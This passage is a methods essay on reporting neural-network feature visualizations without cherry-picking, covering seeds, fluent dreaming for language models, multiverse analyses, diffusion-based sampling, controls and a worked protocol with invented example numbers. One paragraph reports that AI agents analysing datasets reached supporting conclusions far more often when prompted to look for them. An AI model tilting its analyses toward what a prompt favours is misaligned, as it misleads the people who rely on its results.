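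### Ways to report more than one image

Researchers can also reduce the problem by selecting less. There are several ways to do this, and each leaves something out.

| What the researcher publishes | What readers can see | What it costs or leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| One image for every channel | How many channels give a readable picture | Thousands of images, with no sign of how much they vary between seeds |
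| Every seed for a few targets | Whether a pattern recurs | Several times the computing, for targets that the researcher may have picked |
| Randomly drawn targets | Typical results instead of the best ones | Rare but important units may be missing |
| A range from strong activation to natural appearance | How much the picture depends on the prior | Many runs, and a debatable measure of naturalness |
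| Every combination of settings | Which choices the picture depends on | A rapidly growing number of images, from a list of settings that someone had to choose |

Olah and colleagues took the first approach in 2017, in an appendix with images for GoogLeNet's channels. This rules out cherry-picking of channels. But they made all the images with the same recipe, so the appendix can't show which ones would have looked different under another recipe.

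Bladon and Bent's grid of 35 panels follows the second approach, apart from the panel they replaced. They derived the five seeds from a simple formula, printed the activation below each panel and starred the highest in each column, so readers can check the rule. They ran everything on a single consumer graphics card and stopped at five seeds because of the computation required. Five seeds are enough to show that a pattern isn't a fluke, but too few to estimate closely how often it fails to appear. If 45 percent of runs failed to produce a face, all five would still succeed about 5 percent of the time. With ten seeds, a failure rate of 26 percent would give about the same chance that all succeed.

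In *Toward Transparent AI*, a survey of more than 300 works on the inner structure of networks, Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) call cherry-picking "harmful and pervasive". They argue that researchers should test methods on randomly chosen tasks, or on tasks an adversary has chosen for their difficulty. They accept that a striking success can be a useful illustration, but warn that if the field judges methods by their best cases, people will overestimate them and research will drift towards methods that can explain only simple parts of a network.

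### From strong activation to natural text

Work on language models offers a good example of the fourth approach. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, search for short texts that strongly activate a neuron. A text consists of tokens (words or pieces of words), which can't change gradually like pixels, so the search swaps one token at a time and uses gradients to suggest replacements. It maximizes

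$$L_\lambda(t) = f(t) - \lambda H(t),$$

where $f(t)$ is the activation for text $t$ and $H(t)$ is the average cross-entropy, which measures how surprising a language model finds each token. A high $\lambda$ favours natural text and a low one favours activation. The best $\lambda$ differs between neurons, so the method uses eight values at once, from 0.1 to 10. For each of its eight current texts it makes 32 variants, and then keeps the best variant for each $\lambda$. After 300 rounds, the result is a frontier, a series of texts in which more activation always costs some naturalness.

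One test searched for texts that would make the model Pythia-12B predict "dog" next, without using the word itself. The most natural text was "animaux can range from those that can quickly startle a", but "dog" was not the most likely next word. Further along the frontier between naturalness and how strongly the text favoured "dog", the model predicted "dog" after a phrase about a canine that isn't running. The text that favoured "dog" most strongly was a jumble of word fragments and punctuation. A paper that printed only one of these texts would mislead readers about the others.

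Thompson and colleagues also ran the search 60 times on one neuron. Each run's highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2, or from 0 to 8.6 among fairly natural texts (cross-entropy below 5), so the frontier from one run is not enough. Nearly all the texts with activations above 5 contained phrases such as "for example" and "i.e.", or misspellings like "exmaple". Many other kinds of text produced activations below 5, so the label "example" neuron fits only the neuron's strongest responses.

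For a less selective view, they ran the search once on each of six neurons in different layers. For each neuron, they printed the text with the highest activation among those below a fixed limit on surprise. Several of these texts suggest no obvious concept. *ADAPT* (2026), a later method for visualizing language-model features, describes the same trade-off between activation and fluency.

Researchers could do the same for images by repeating the optimization with several regularizer strengths and printing each result with its activation. An image's naturalness is harder to measure, because any measure of it is itself a prior. Still, readers would learn more from a row of five images ranging from noise to a clear dog than from the clear dog alone.

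### Reporting every combination

A multiverse analysis runs every defensible combination of choices and reports all the results. The practice comes from statistics, where these choices can change a study's conclusion. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) describes a project in which 29 teams analysed the same data on whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not.

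Bertran and colleagues repeated this kind of study with AI agents, which completed 4,946 analyses of three datasets. Another AI model checked the analyses and passed about two thirds of them. Agents with identical data still reached opposite conclusions. They reported support for the hypothesis 34 to 66 percentage points more often when the prompt openly encouraged them to search for supporting results than when it called the hypothesis implausible. Removing the analyses that failed the check narrowed this gap but did not close it.

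The same automation would make it easy to produce thousands of feature visualizations and keep only the best one, but it also makes it practical to report all of them. Bertran and colleagues want AI-generated analyses to come with the exact prompts and a specification curve, a chart that sorts all results by size and marks below each one which choices produced it. A version for feature visualization could sort the images by the share of blind raters who recognized the concept in the caption. If the Fourier images cluster at one end, the recipe strongly influences what people see.

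There is some evidence that readers can make good use of so much material. In *Agentic Path Maps*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026) showed 48 people the results of data analyses described as AI-generated. Participants saw either one analysis with an extreme result, or three or nine analyses that included the extremes. On a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (all the way), those who saw several analyses moved 0.28 less from their initial belief towards the extreme result. They also spent about 138 seconds longer on the task and found it more demanding. The estimated extra benefit of nine analyses over three was small, and too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

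Participants rarely thought of alternative analyses, so a reader who sees one image probably won't imagine the missing ones either. But this study used numbers rather than pictures, and the single result was deliberately extreme. The researchers also removed outliers in a way they had not planned. A sensible compromise might be to print the three images with the lowest, middle and highest blind ratings and put the full set online.

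### Choosing the multiverse selectively

Someone still has to decide which settings are defensible. Suppose the Fourier recipe gives a face in 8 of 10 runs, and two other parameterizations give one in 1 of 10 runs each. Overall, 10 of 30 images show a face, or 33 percent. If a researcher adds four slight variations of the Fourier recipe, each also giving a face in 8 of 10 runs, the total rises to 42 of 70, or 60 percent, although nothing about the unit has changed. A critic could lower the figure by adding unregularized pixels, which give noise for almost any unit. Reporting each parameterization separately prevents this, because readers could see that the new rows repeat an old one.

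Bertran and colleagues list constructing the multiverse selectively among the field's persistent problems. In *ForkSCOPE*, Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026) discuss Del Giudice and Gangestad's objection that most multiverse analyses don't justify the alternatives they include, and that an uncurated collection can become a "black hole" of results nobody can interpret.

A fixed list of choices, by contrast, leaves out the ones nobody thought of. According to Balaji and colleagues, about a third of 1,120 choices recovered from the AI agents' analyses did not fit the predefined categories. In an earlier project with 73 human teams, the choices the organizers identified explained only 2.6 percent of the variation in results. Feature visualization has many such unlisted choices, including how the software pads the edges of an image and rounds numbers.

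The tool *ForkSCOPE* extracts analysis choices from code. Its viewer shows where analyses differ but hides how each option affects the outcome, so that people can't favour the options that give the answer they want. A simple equivalent for feature visualization is to settle the list of settings before anyone sees a picture, preferably with someone who has no stake in the result.

### Explaining a feature with a distribution

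A researcher can also publish samples from a distribution, as Zhou and colleagues proposed in May 2026. Their formula from the previous section,

$$q(x) \propto p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)},$$

comes from keeping $q$ as close as possible to the natural distribution $p$ at a chosen average activation. If $\beta$ is the Lagrange multiplier for that activation level, the best $q$ satisfies

$$\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)} = \beta s(x) + \text{constant},$$

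and taking the exponential of both sides gives the formula. The chosen activation level determines $\beta$, so a researcher can fix it in advance. Publishing the first four samples would then be a complete selection rule.

Zhou and colleagues also used the toy simulation described earlier to compare the stability of this approach with that of a threshold. When they raised the target slightly from an average score of 7, the thresholded distribution moved by 0.035 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the tilted one moved by 0.019. The thresholded samples also clustered more just above the cut-off. At an average score of 5, the two methods' samples clustered almost identically, so the advantage depends on how extreme the activations are.

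Nobody can write down $p$ for real images, so Zhou and colleagues' method, EnergyDPS, uses a diffusion model in its place.

1. Start with random noise.
2. Let the diffusion model estimate what the finished image will look like.
3. Measure the feature's activation on this estimate, and compute how changes to the noisy image would raise it.
4. Remove a little noise as usual, and add a small push in that direction, with a strength proportional to $\beta$.
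5. Repeat from step 2 until no noise is left.

On the 100 DINOv3 features from the blinded test described earlier, average activations were similar, at 16.2 for EnergyDPS, 16.5 for MACO and 15.3 for DiffExplainer. EnergyDPS scored highest on one automatic measure of image quality (0.58, against 0.42 and 0.33). On another, EnergyDPS and DiffExplainer scored almost the same (6.78 and 6.75), and MACO scored 4.49. The two AI models in the blinded test also rated EnergyDPS highest. Raters' descriptions of its images agreed with each other slightly more than their descriptions of the other methods' images.

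However, the diffusion model is a learned prior and would improve the look of the images for any target. The blinded test included no meaningless features, so we don't know what score attractive pictures of a random direction would get, which makes the average of 2.92 out of 4 hard to interpret.

The prior can also hide patterns that the feature responds to. In the earlier example with three kinds of image, the kind with the highest activation made up 72 percent of the samples at $\beta = 2$. If the generator produces that kind only a tenth as often as it occurs in reality, its share drops to 20 percent. A pattern that the generator never produces won't appear, however strongly the feature responds to it. Zhou and colleagues also note that the method is slower and needs more memory than ordinary optimization.

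### Controls

A control shows what the same procedure produces when there is nothing to find. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) uses saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a photograph that supposedly influenced a network's decision, to show why controls matter. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the trained weights with random ones and found that many saliency methods still produced nearly the same maps, which often resembled the output of a simple edge detector. People found the maps convincing mainly because edges look meaningful, rather than because of the network's training.

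No one seems to have published the equivalent test for optimized images. A researcher could easily run it by applying the 2017 recipe to GoogLeNet with random weights, mixing the results with images from the trained network, and asking people what they see. If the untrained network gives only textures, the dogs and cars in the usual pictures depend on training. The test is even more important with a learned prior, because a generator trained on photographs may draw a dog for an untrained network too.

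Random directions in a trained network are a stricter control, because they keep everything the network has learned and remove only the reason for choosing this target. As described earlier, people can often interpret the images these directions produce, so the useful measure is the difference between how often they can do so for random directions and for units. Bladon and Bent used a different baseline, the predicted activation for five noise images per region. This comparison shows that the optimization raised the activation, but a meaningless image could also exceed the baseline.

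Blind rating limits the influence of the viewer's expectations. The raters in Zhou and colleagues' study were shown neither the method nor any text label, and they described the images as well as scoring them. Written descriptions are more informative than scores alone, because five people may all rate an image as clear while each sees something different in it. Blinding works best if the control images are shuffled in with the others, because raters may otherwise assume that every image has a hidden meaning and try hard to find it.

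### Predictions that can fail

These measures concern whether the picture is typical and readable, not whether its caption is true. Räuker and colleagues write that saying "this looks like X" about a visualization gives a hypothesis about the neuron, not a conclusion. Leavitt and Morcos write that visual inspection may be a Rorschach test, in which researchers find what they already believed. They recommend stating a claim that could turn out to be wrong.

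They show how to strengthen a claim about units in steps. "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of the network" is too vague to test. "We should find feature-selective neurons" is testable, but finding some proves little without a baseline. A strong version is that switching off curve-selective units will reduce accuracy on round objects, and that switching off more selective units will reduce it more. It also includes a rival hypothesis, that the network relies on directions spread over many units, and the result that would favour that rival.

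A caption can go through the same steps. "Unit 12 is about dogs" is too vague to test. A more specific version is "Among new photographs from all levels of activation, those with dog faces activate unit 12 more than those with cat faces or brown fur." This prediction would have failed for the GoogLeNet unit that looked like a dog-head detector but responded mostly to fur. A prediction about switching the unit off tests more, since a unit can respond to dogs without affecting the network's answers.

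For models of the brain, the corresponding test is to show the images to people. Bladon and Bent haven't done this, but Shinkle and Lescroart (2025) did it with another model in *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*. They trained it on two hours of film clips to predict brain scans from an image classifier's activations. Then they used the Fourier recipe to optimize images for five visual regions and showed the images to people in a scanner.

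In each of two people, four of the five regions responded more to images made for them than to images made for other regions. The difference was statistically significant in three regions for one person, but only in the face area for the other. In a further experiment, the researchers made images from the average of one group of four people and showed the images to four other people. The difference was significant in three regions, including the face area. The results are mixed for single regions but better than chance. They show that optimized images can activate a real brain region and not just the model of it. They don't confirm what the images depict, because the researchers judged it only by eye.

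For TRIBE v2, the model that Bladon and Bent used, the closest evidence comes from a test without optimized images. *Can a Neural Encoding Model Replicate an fMRI Visualization Study?* compares the model's predictions with 14 clusters of activity from an earlier study of human volunteers. The model predicted the direction of the effect correctly in 11. Guessing would get at least 11 right about 3 percent of the time if the clusters were independent, which they probably aren't. Some of the predicted effects were also close to zero.

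### A worked protocol

The following plan combines these measures for a small study of four units. It should take a few days, and the researcher makes most of the decisions before generating the first image.

1. **Targets.** Draw four channels at random from one layer. For each, look at the ten photographs that activate it most, and write down a caption.
2. **Settings.** Choose three parameterizations, such as pixels with a smoothness penalty, Fourier coefficients and MACO. Tune them on other channels, then fix every setting, including the step at which each run stops.
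3. **Seeds.** Use seeds 1 to 10, with one run each and no repeats. Four targets, three parameterizations and ten seeds give 120 images.
4. **Control.** Draw ten random directions in the same layer and make four images of each with every parameterization, which gives another 120.
5. **Registration.** Publish the plan with a date before making any of the 240 images.
6. **Rating.** Shuffle the images and remove all labels. Three people write down what they see in each, with "nothing recognizable" as an option. Someone who doesn't know where the images came from then compares the descriptions with the four captions. An image counts as a match if at least two descriptions fit.
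7. **Report.** Give the number of matches for every combination of target and parameterization, next to the control. Put all 240 images online, and print the image from seed 1 for each combination, whatever it looks like.

At 15 seconds per image, the rating takes each person an hour. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Unit and caption | Pixels with penalty | Fourier coefficients | MACO |
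|---|---|---|---|
| A, dog face | 2 of 10 (control: 0 of 40) | 8 of 10 (1 of 40) | 9 of 10 (3 of 40) |
| B, wheel | 0 of 10 (0 of 40) | 1 of 10 (0 of 40) | 2 of 10 (1 of 40) |
| C, curved lines | 7 of 10 (26 of 40) | 9 of 10 (33 of 40) | 8 of 10 (30 of 40) |
| D, bird | 0 of 10 (0 of 40) | 0 of 10 (1 of 40) | 7 of 10 (5 of 40) |

With two of the parameterizations, Unit A gives dog faces far more often than the control does, so neither a lucky seed nor the recipe alone is likely to explain them. Unit B produced three wheels in 30 attempts, and under the usual practice a paper could have printed one of them as the picture of the unit. Unit C gives curved lines nearly every time, but random directions do too, so its readable pictures are almost no evidence of what it encodes. Unit D gives birds only with MACO, and does so more often than the control. The unit therefore probably contributes something,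 but that could be a curved edge that MACO tends to turn into a bird.

Ten runs per combination is still few. If 8 of 10 match, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44 to 97 percent. If all three of the control's dog faces in the MACO column came from the same random direction, then one direction in ten behaves much like unit A, and the unit is less special than it seems. With more computing time, adding directions would be better than adding seeds.

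The images may also show a pattern that nobody wrote down in advance. If most of unit B's pictures show spirals, the researcher can report this as a new hypothesis and test it with seeds 11 to 20. For units A and D, the next step is to have people predict each unit's response to new photographs, including dogs and birds that activate it only weakly.

A dishonest researcher could still secretly run the plan several times with different targets and register only the version that worked. An auditor can make this much harder by choosing the targets and seeds after the company has handed over the network.
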